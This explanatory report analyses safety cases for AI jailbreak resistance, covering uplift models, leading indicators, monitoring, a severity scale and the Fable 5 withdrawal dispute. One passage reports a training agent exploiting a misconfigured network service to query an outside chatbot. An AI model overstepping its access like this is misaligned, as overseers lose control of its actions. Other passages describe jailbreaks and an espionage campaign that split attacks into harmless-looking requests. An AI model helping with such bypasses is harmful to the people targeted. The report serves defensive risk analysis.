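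Brown and Cox recommend identifying the range of plausible probabilities and choosing the action with the least bad worst case. The developer in the example could require safeguards that keep the uplift below 0.1 however patient attackers are on average. This takes about 118 days of evasion, compared with 94 if the developer trusts the estimate of 60 days. With the extra 24 days, the developer doesn't need to know how patient attackers are, although the calculation still assumes an exponential distribution and 20 attempts a year.

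Attackers' reactions can also work in the developer's favour. Brown and Cox note that credible information about defences may persuade attackers not to try, an effect with no counterpart in the study of earthquakes. Publishing convincing evidence of strong safeguards might therefore reduce the number of attempts, which the uplift model holds fixed.

### Is an uncertain model better than none?

Clymer and colleagues defend their toy model by arguing that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all", but they advise caution when a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details. This defence is reasonable, because a company that refuses to estimate attackers' patience still has to decide whether 100 days of evasion is enough, and its decision will depend on a guess that nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that published numbers let experts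 find exactly where they disagree.

The defence supports comparing the model's estimates better than it supports judging whether any one of them is safe. In every row of the sensitivity table, cutting evasion from 100 days to one raises the uplift at least threefold, so the model gives good reason to treat jailbreak resistance as load-bearing. It gives much weaker support to a claim that 0.086 is safely below 0.1. A company that sees only the final number might easily think that claim is just as well supported.

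The model is also best suited to harms that require many answers over weeks or months, because evading the safeguards then takes up much of the attacker's total time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests could cause significant harm. Suppose a skilled attacker needs only three answers, which cut the work from 180 days to 100, and needs five days to get them despite the safeguards. With the other inputs unchanged, the uplift is 0.139 without safeguards and 0.124 with them. The same safeguards that removed 87% of the uplift for novices remove only 11% here. A developer worried about such attackers would need another way to reduce the risk, such as keeping the critical knowledge out of the AI model's training data.

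## How can a weakening assumption be noticed and answered in time?

In the worked example, the company could release its model because evading the safeguards took attackers 100 days. At 94 days, the risk would have reached its limit. The 100-day figure came from tests before release. After release, attackers share methods, developers change classifiers, and better tools appear. The company needs to detect falling resistance before it reaches 94 days and have a response ready.

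### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

Dewar's assumption-based planning has three tools for load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions. A signpost is an event or threshold, fixed in advance, which shows that an assumption is broken or dangerously weak. Someone planning dinner on a restaurant's patio might use the morning's weather forecast as a signpost. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. If the planner's car is unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and asking the neighbours in advance whether they would lend theirs is a hedging action.

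| | Dinner on the patio | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | The forecast is for rain | Someone offers a working universal jailbreak for less than $30,000 |
| Shaping action | Reserve the table | Retrain the classifiers on every jailbreak found |
| Hedging action | Arrange to borrow a car | Build and rehearse a switch that sends all biology requests to an older model |

The price signpost comes from the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, in which the developer buys a jailbreak on the black market once its price falls to what a novice could afford. A falling price is useful evidence because it reflects what sellers know about how hard jailbreaks are to find. But few people trade in this market, some offers will be frauds, and a seller can sell the same jailbreak again after the developer has bought it. If somebody posts a jailbreak for free, its price drops to zero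 without first falling to $30,000. The developer therefore needs other signposts too.

A signpost should also leave time to act. Suppose resistance has been falling by 15 days a month and a fix takes a month. A signpost at 94 days would trip only when the risk had reached the limit, so the company should set it at 109 days.

Dewar found that people usually think of shaping actions more easily than hedging actions. AI developers have good reason to work on both, because a hedge takes preparation. A company that starts building its switch on the day a universal jailbreak appears will have to test it, warn customers and argue about the lost revenue while attackers use the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers hold drills before release.

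### Leading indicators in safety engineering

Leveson adapted Dewar's method for engineers who run dangerous systems. Her "leading indicator" is a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed, or that its validity or vulnerability is changing. She thinks most major accidents follow a slow drift towards higher risk, which people could detect by monitoring the right assumptions.

Her first example is the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984. The plant was losing money, and its managers were cutting costs. Staff turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical at a safe temperature and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so the alarm no longer worked as an early indicator of danger. An audit two years before the release had reported that many safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, but Union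 Carbide did not make sure that the plant fixed them.

Collecting more data isn't a solution in itself. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and Leveson writes that none of them helped to predict the loss. She asks engineers to derive each indicator from a particular assumption and to record how they will check it, when they will check it and what they will do if the assumption has failed. She also wants somebody to be responsible for collecting the data. For jailbreak resistance, some entries might look like this, with invented details:

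| Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices can't afford a jailbreak | Search forums and black markets for offers | Daily | Buy the jailbreak, retrain, and block more borderline requests until a retest |
| People who find jailbreaks report them | Measure how long reporters wait for an answer | Weekly | Add reviewers when the typical wait passes two days |
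| Every access route runs the tested classifiers | Compare the versions in use | At each update | Restore the tested version |
| Open models can't do the hardest steps | Run capability tests on new open models | At each major release | Retest the safeguards on the steps that open models still fail |

The row about waiting times is based on Leveson's example of a safety authority at NASA. If its reviews took longer and longer, engineers would start working around it, so longer waits were a warning that the authority was losing influence. Similarly, a researcher who hears nothing back about a jailbreak may publish it. The December 2026 complaint that Anthropic was not answering emails about a bypass would, if accurate, be a warning of this kind.

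Leveson uses "signpost" more narrowly than Dewar. For her, it marks a change that engineers foresaw and prepared a response to, such as new construction next to a plant. For unforeseen changes, she relies on assumption checking, in which people regularly ask whether the assumptions behind the design are still true. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. One assumption behind the safety system was that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, but for some time only one had been working at night. Another was that the airline was training its pilots to obey the automatic collision warning over a controller, and apparently nobody was responsible for making sure. Checking could have revealed both failures before the accident.

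An AI developer can foresee that it will update a classifier and plan a retest. It is less likely to foresee a contractor guessing the web address of a restricted model, and only a regular check of who can reach which version would catch that.

### What developers watch after release

Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 report acknowledged that the effectiveness of the company's safeguards "may shift dynamically". Besides real-time classifiers, it listed offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response, which catch different jailbreaks.

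Bug bounties and reporting channels bring in jailbreaks from people who want money, credit or a safer product. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it opened a programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and announced a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. The team can shorten the time between a report and a response but not the wait for a report, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has no reason to send one.

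Continued red teaming can find a jailbreak that nobody has reported, and it is the only one of these measures that keeps the estimate of evasion time up to date. A bounty shows that somebody found a jailbreak, but usually not how many hours other people spent trying and failing to find one.

To catch a jailbreak that attackers keep to themselves, the developer has to look at how people use the model. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days for this purpose, a policy it says "carries real costs" with customers. Stored conversations let investigators who learn of a jailbreak today search for people who used it last week.

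Thirty days is short compared with how long the attacks that worry developers most would last. In the worked example, an attacker needs 60 answers over 120 days, so the stored data would hold about 15 of them on any given day. If the developer discovers a jailbreak six weeks after someone used it, the conversations may already have been deleted, unless an earlier warning led the developer to keep them. A longer period would help investigators, but it would also place more of those burdens on customers, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong.

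OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, discusses similar issues. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users who misuse its public models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The agents and reviewers can combine information from several accounts. This helps against an attacker who splits a harmful task across accounts, but not against one who takes some of the pieces to another company's model.

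OpenAI also investigates any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm. This is sensible for a load-bearing assumption, because a harmless bypass may use a method that would also work for a harmful request. OpenAI says it will disclose breaches where possible and appropriate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reports that any employee can propose an incident for disclosure and that the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Outsiders therefore learn of a failing safeguard only if a group inside the company agrees to tell them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the stages of a response as detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting.

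### How long does a fix take?

The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours, but real repairs have been slower. Anthropic had its improved classifier ready 18 days after the export-control order, even though it considered the bypass minor. It spent "several weeks" rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier because it wanted to permit harmless questions without making the classifier easier to bypass.

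A developer can respond to a new jailbreak quickly by blocking far more than necessary while it develops a narrower fix. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and loosened the restriction later, and a company could return to such a setting within hours if it had kept the old classifier ready. Legitimate users would lose access for a while, so the company should decide beforehand how severe a jailbreak must be to justify such a broad block.

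Most of the delay in stopping a model can come after a person has started reviewing the problem, as an incident in OpenAI's own research shows. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but that the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It now has a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That system is not for misuse by the public, and the 35 seconds do not include the time before someone gives the order.

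### Is one month soon enough?

Whether a response is fast enough depends on how quickly attackers can turn a jailbreak into harm. Clymer and colleagues tested their one-month limit with a simulation. It scatters the starting dates of misuse attempts over the life of the deployment and then makes a universal jailbreak appear on a chosen day. Until that day, each attacker's chance of success rises slowly, as it would against working safeguards. From then on it rises as fast as it would with an unguarded model, starting from whatever the attacker has already achieved. (The printed pseudocode counts this earlier progress twice, which would exaggerate the risk.)

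The risk, averaged over many runs, climbs after the jailbreak appears, crosses the threshold three months later and eventually levels off. If the developer needs one month to respond, it has two months to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month response is fast enough, because even if no fix works, the developer can restrict access in time.

The simulation makes three assumptions:

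1. Once the safeguards fail, the model is exactly as helpful as the version without safeguards.
2. How fast an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on what that chance already is and on which model is available. Someone halfway through an attempt therefore continues from the halfway point at the new speed.
3. The jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they start.

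The first is cautious, since some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The second ignores that attackers can store answers. Someone with a universal jailbreak could collect months' worth of answers in an afternoon and work through them even after the developer has fixed the jailbreak or restricted access. The third is not cautious, because news of a jailbreak could attract new attackers or prompt people who were waiting to begin.

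The three-month figure also depends heavily on the inputs. In the worked example, attackers need 120 days to get their 60 answers with the safeguards working and 20 days without them. If they collect answers at a steady rate, a universal jailbreak raises that rate from one every two days to three a day. Someone who has already worked for 90 days has 45 answers and needs five more days instead of 30. Because many attackers are already partway through, successes start to rise on the first day of the jailbreak.

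| Time until the developer closes the jailbreak | Uplift over the following year |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak appears | 0.086 |
| 1 day | 0.089 |
| 7 days | **0.115** |
| 30 days | **0.183** |
| 90 days | **0.279** |

The values in bold are over the company's limit of 0.1. With these inputs, a month is far too slow. The company would have to close the jailbreak within about three and a half days, including the time it takes to notice it. A developer that adopts the one-month rule therefore needs to run the simulation with its own estimates. It should estimate cautiously how far along existing attackers might be, because attackers who have already made progress make the early days the most dangerous.

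Some attacks don't take months even at the start. If a jailbroken model let a criminal break into a company's network and lock its files in two days, the criminal could do this 15 times during a one-month response. Even if the model were retrained daily, the criminal could get halfway through an attack, and the jailbreak might go unnoticed until the files were locked. Clymer and colleagues left this problem open.

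For fast harms, the developer has to rely more on measures that work before anyone has noticed a jailbreak. It can set its classifiers to block more borderline requests. It can also suspend suspicious accounts automatically and reserve the most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. All of these measures inconvenience honest users. When harms are slow, a developer can spare users some of this by relying on detection.

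### Grading a jailbreak

A developer that receives many reports has to decide which ones justify waking people up or restricting access. In July 2026, after a dispute over how serious one bypass of Fable 5 was, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes:

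| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level output that could have severe consequences | Nothing that existing tools can't do |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | Many different attacks | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the known method into an attack | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
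| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | It is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or "informational", however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, they add up the four scores and convert the total into one of four levels: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

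Reviewers may raise the resulting level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need its own response, nobody can fix the weakness soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers take over servers. The example assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have given the attacker a great deal and been severe. If a jailbreak got a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because the tools available to everyone else have improved and every scanner now detects the flaw.

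The example also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell and nothing else would score zero for breadth because it worked on a single vulnerability, but in 2021 that vulnerability alone could have caused enormous damage. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers almost exactly this case, though a reviewer has to recognise that it applies.

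### What the scale leaves to judgement

Much of the result depends on which tools the reviewer compares the model with. Anthropic mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and comparable publicly deployed resources. If another company's model can find the same flaw only after being jailbroken, one reviewer might count that model as an existing tool and another might not. Because a gain of zero over existing tools ends the scoring, this choice can turn a serious finding into an informational one. The developer, who would rather not have a serious finding, usually makes the choice first.

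Discoverability is hard to judge for a different reason. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on that axis, but the researcher can't know whether anyone else has found it. The score can also rise sharply overnight if somebody posts the jailbreak, so reviewers have to repeat the scoring when circumstances change. The Log4Shell example shows the same need when a score should fall.

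Adding the scores lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. A public, easy method with a small capability gain could then receive the same level as a secret one that greatly helps experts. The developer should probably block the public method today, but may have time to develop a careful fix for the secret one.

The scale doesn't set deadlines either. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, which is much too late for a leading indicator. A developer could make the scale more useful by setting a response time for every level and recording in its register of assumptions the longest time it would leave a CJS-3 jailbreak open. It would need a separate scale for biology,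 where finding the same output in a textbook would not show whether the model had made it usable for a novice.

### Safety cases that change during operation

Safety engineers call a safety case that people keep revising while the system is in use a dynamic safety case. Clymer and colleagues describe writing one as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and their method provides most of what it needs. After release, the red team's results keep updating the estimate of risk, and the developer compares a forecast for the following month with the limit. Here is how this might look for the company in the worked example, if its safeguards had started out stronger:

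| Month | Days needed to evade safeguards | Uplift now | Forecast for next month if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 115 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
| March | 100 | 0.086 | **0.124** |

In March the uplift is still below the limit of 0.1, so a safety case based only on current uplift would pass. But the forecast fails, so the company has to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access now. The same figures looked acceptable when the company was deciding whether to release the model, because a single estimate of 100 days doesn't show whether resistance is rising or falling.

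Revision also creates an opportunity to cheat. Without touching its safeguards, the company could lower the forecast from 0.124 to 0.095, back under the limit, by deciding that attackers will spend 50 days on average instead of 60. The change would be easy to defend, since nobody knows attackers' patience to within ten days. One protection is to add new test results to the case automatically but require someone outside the release team to approve any change to the limit or the experts' estimates. The developer should also keep the old figures, so that a reviewer can see whether the estimates tend to change just when the case is about to fail.

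Companies' formal commitments follow a slower schedule. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reconsider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports under EU rules. It must also update them if a model's abilities change materially or a new integration raises the risk. A developer that retrained its classifiers every day would replace them about 180 times between two such reviews. A review every six months may be enough to reconsider the structure of the argument, such as whether novices are still the right attackers to worry about, but the claim about jailbreak resistance needs checking far more often.

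Success can make it harder to insist on such checks. Dewar warns that organisations often forget the assumptions behind a plan that is working, or stop questioning them. A company that has gone two years without a serious jailbreak may start to see its red team as an unnecessary expense, even though the team's results are the main evidence that the safeguards still work.

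## What has happened when safeguards failed in deployment?

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government forced the company to withdraw it because of a jailbreak. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, while the Trump administration says that it exposed a dangerous model and that Anthropic declined to fix it.

### How Fable 5 came to be withdrawn

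When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it described the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards.

On release day, Xander Davies of AISI said that within a few hours of access, its red team had a jailbreak that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, he said, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a harmful task with software tools (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

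Amazon's researchers found their bypass the same week and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack on a rival. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

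Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of US export controls against a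 particular frontier model.

The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers who had prepared to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, could keep working.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

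### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X. Fortune (2026) paraphrased him as saying that a "highly credible, trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Sacks said that Amodei called the jailbreak no serious risk and refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

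The administration's best argument came from Anthropic's own warnings. For months the company had described the hacking skills of its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that Anthropic then released one. Anthropic answers that Fable 5 has safeguards, but any way past them would alarm an official who believed the warnings. The official couldn't tell from one bypass how much more a small variation might unlock, and could see taking the model offline for a few days as a precaution with little downside.

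An official also told Axios that the administration had not acted against other companies because it believed their models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos and so were not national security threats. This is an inability argument rather than a safeguards argument, because it rests on the models' limited capabilities.

The evidence for drawing the line there is mixed. AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos in cyberattack tests, although it apparently compared GPT-5.5 with April's Mythos Preview, not the newer model. AISI also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. On jailbreak resistance alone, GPT-5.5 was the more obvious model to withdraw.

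The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked.

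The order's form fits these worries better than a jailbreak. It restricted people by nationality, though an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users don't need to bypass safeguards that Anthropic has already removed for them. However, the government may have chosen export controls only because they were the fastest power available. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the order stretched laws never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was "on very shaky legal ground".

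### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and the results were harmless. On the night of the shutdown, it described the results as a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later found in tests that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, which cites Politico, Amodei told officials in three phone calls that the bypass did not amount to a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its guardrails, but they were unconvinced.

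Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. This prediction is reasonable, given that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

Anthropic's claim that the bypass reached only borderline behaviour is less well supported. Its first statement mentioned vulnerabilities but left out that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of them, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, a category it wanted the classifiers to block entirely. The case for calling the bypass minor therefore depends on the code adding little to what other models could produce. That is a good argument about harm, but it doesn't show that the classifier worked as intended.

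Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. In her view, the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and defenders need models that answer such questions. Kahn (2026) reported that she also found the bypass easy, but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it.

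Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, considers guardrails even less important. He told Herrera and Nolan that people will find vulnerabilities anyway and that AI only helps them do it faster, so the government should concentrate on making computers harder to attack. On this view, safeguards give defenders time to repair their systems. Jenkins said that in a demonstration he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". If so, the demonstration supports his argument, but it also looks bad for Anthropic, which lists ransomware as an example of prohibited use.

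If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's technical staff seem to have thought better of Fable 5's safeguards than its political leaders did. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order and treated the safeguards as inadequate. Both judgements could be right, since strong safeguards can still have a weak spot, but "extraordinarily strong" is not a measure of how many hours an attacker would need.

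### Which premise failed?

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic set out the premise behind the release. It had aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and stop successful attacks through monitoring. The first part allows three kinds of jailbreak and rules out one:

| | Narrow | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Allowed | Would refute the premise |
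| Expensive | Allowed | Allowed, if monitoring catches its use in time |

Amazon's bypass took little effort, but by Anthropic's account it was narrow, so it did not refute the premise. It left the premise's claim about monitoring largely untested, because Amazon reported the bypass and Anthropic did not have to find it in traffic.

AISI's results challenge the premise more than Amazon's do. A few specialists made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak in about three days. They had not finished, and outsiders may be less skilled, but another two weeks might have been enough. Even if they had finished, nobody could have said whether the premise had failed, because Anthropic had not stated how many hours or dollars counted as "very expensive".

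The government appears to have relied on a stronger premise, that nobody could jailbreak the model. This is an inference, since Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails that people can't bypass. Axios listed making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one option for resolving the dispute, but noted that this might not be achievable. The Decoder raised the same doubt in its headline, *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

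The most revealing evidence is an official's complaint to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had known, and said so at the launch. The complaint makes sense only if the mere possibility of a jailbreak was a reason not to release the model.

Other remarks from the same side suggest a weaker standard, under which jailbreaks are tolerable as long as the developer takes them seriously and responds. One source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Sacks described a request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and predicted that the issue would be easy to resolve.

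The outcome of the dispute also fits the weaker standard. Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, so someone who tried it 100 times could have up to a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government accepted this, so its final condition can't have been a model that nobody could jailbreak. Probably different officials held different standards in June, and the weaker one prevailed once technical staff were involved.

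Anthropic's account raises a problem for the weaker standard too. If the company really had 90 minutes and no details, it couldn't have made a proper fix, since the new classifier took 18 days. A rehearsed switch that sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 might have offered an alternative to leaving Fable 5 as it was or withdrawing it. The switch would have been crude and unpopular with programmers, but much less disruptive than a shutdown for everyone. It is impossible to know whether officials would have accepted it.

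The premise that most clearly failed was Anthropic's unstated assumption that the government would agree with it about which jailbreaks were serious. The assumption fails the negation test badly, because once officials disagreed, the company had to abandon its release plan, even though its argument that the model was safe might still have been correct. The assumption was also plainly vulnerable, since relations between the two sides were already poor. They also disagreed about whether the government had approved the release. Axios reports that Anthropic says it received explicit approval, while officials say the company failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

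Anthropic later acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and it offered its severity scale as a first attempt at one.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. The terms require Anthropic to find and respond to problems, which resembles the weakest of the five claims a developer can make about jailbreaks. They don't set a level of jailbreak resistance.

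Anthropic made its own commitments more specific:

- The government gets early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares the new safeguards so that the government can test them.
- Anthropic provides staff and computing power for joint research.
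- It works with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Early testing of the safeguards is the most useful of these for a safety case. The government's testers can raise an objection while the developer still has time to answer it, and they will know what the safeguards are supposed to block. But the US government had already helped red-team Fable 5 before launch, so early access won't prevent another dispute unless both sides also decide what result would stop a release.

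Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as an uneasy truce and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a strong reason to avoid another shutdown, even if it thinks an objection is mistaken. That could make it more careful about real weaknesses, but it could also lead it to block harmless work that looks bad in a report, as the first repair did by flagging routine coding and debugging more often.

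The dispute affected other developers. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Under such a law, a developer could at least write the legal test into its safety case.

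### Attackers who got through

The Fable 5 dispute was about what attackers might do. After Pliny claimed a jailbreak in the first days of the release, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and told SecurityWeek that it had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September, in which attackers used an earlier version of Claude. Anthropic was highly confident that they were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with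 people making a few important decisions in each attack.

The attackers presented their work as legitimate security testing, and each task looked harmless on its own. A safeguard that judges requests one at a time relies on a harmful purpose being visible in a single request, which it was not here. The attackers did not need a universal jailbreak, because their requests resembled those that security professionals make every day.

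Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the victims and the authorities. It then expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers for malicious activity. Monitoring stopped the campaign only after some break-ins had succeeded, so for those victims, the claim that the developer will close a jailbreak before it leads to serious harm was false. Claude's mistakes gave them some protection, since it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery. A developer can't rely on such mistakes for long, because each new model is likely to make fewer of them.

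The government's response to the two episodes had little to do with the harm done. Break-ins in 2025 led to no recall of Claude, while Fable 5 was taken offline worldwide over a bypass with no reported victims. The difference makes some sense if officials were judging future risk, because Fable 5 was far more capable. It also means a developer can't infer from past incidents how regulators will treat the next one.

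### Universal jailbreaks since July

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July with safeguards for High capability in both cybersecurity and biology. It said the models did not reach Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, published by the security company Penligent, reports that, according to the system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. Some took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model any worse at them.

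According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced the attacks and mitigated them before release. These mitigations address the known attacks, but a new universal jailbreak in every round suggests that there are more to find. OpenAI had responded similarly to AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, by updating its safeguards several times. The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. A safety case that relies on such a fix should treat it as untested.

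*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result and these findings can both be right. AISI's specialists adapted their attacks to the model before OpenAI had mitigated them, while FAR.AI ran its fixed list of attacks after those mitigations.

Anthropic's claim has changed since June, when it reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Later in the year, *Made with Fable 5.1*, published at that model's launch, reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. On the company's draft severity scale, a universal jailbreak could score below critical if it took great skill to use and only a trusted researcher knew about it. The newer claim would remain true if someone had found such a jailbreak, though it doesn't imply that anyone has.

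Fable 5.1 also reversed part of the policy behind the June dispute. Anyone can now use it to find software vulnerabilities, though it still sends requests to develop exploits to a weaker model. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained through their bypass is therefore now permitted, but the exploit code would still count as a breach. This change and more precise classifiers have led the cyber safeguards to interrupt an average Claude Code session about 60% less often. This supports Anthropic's view that the original policy blocked requests that were well short of harmful.

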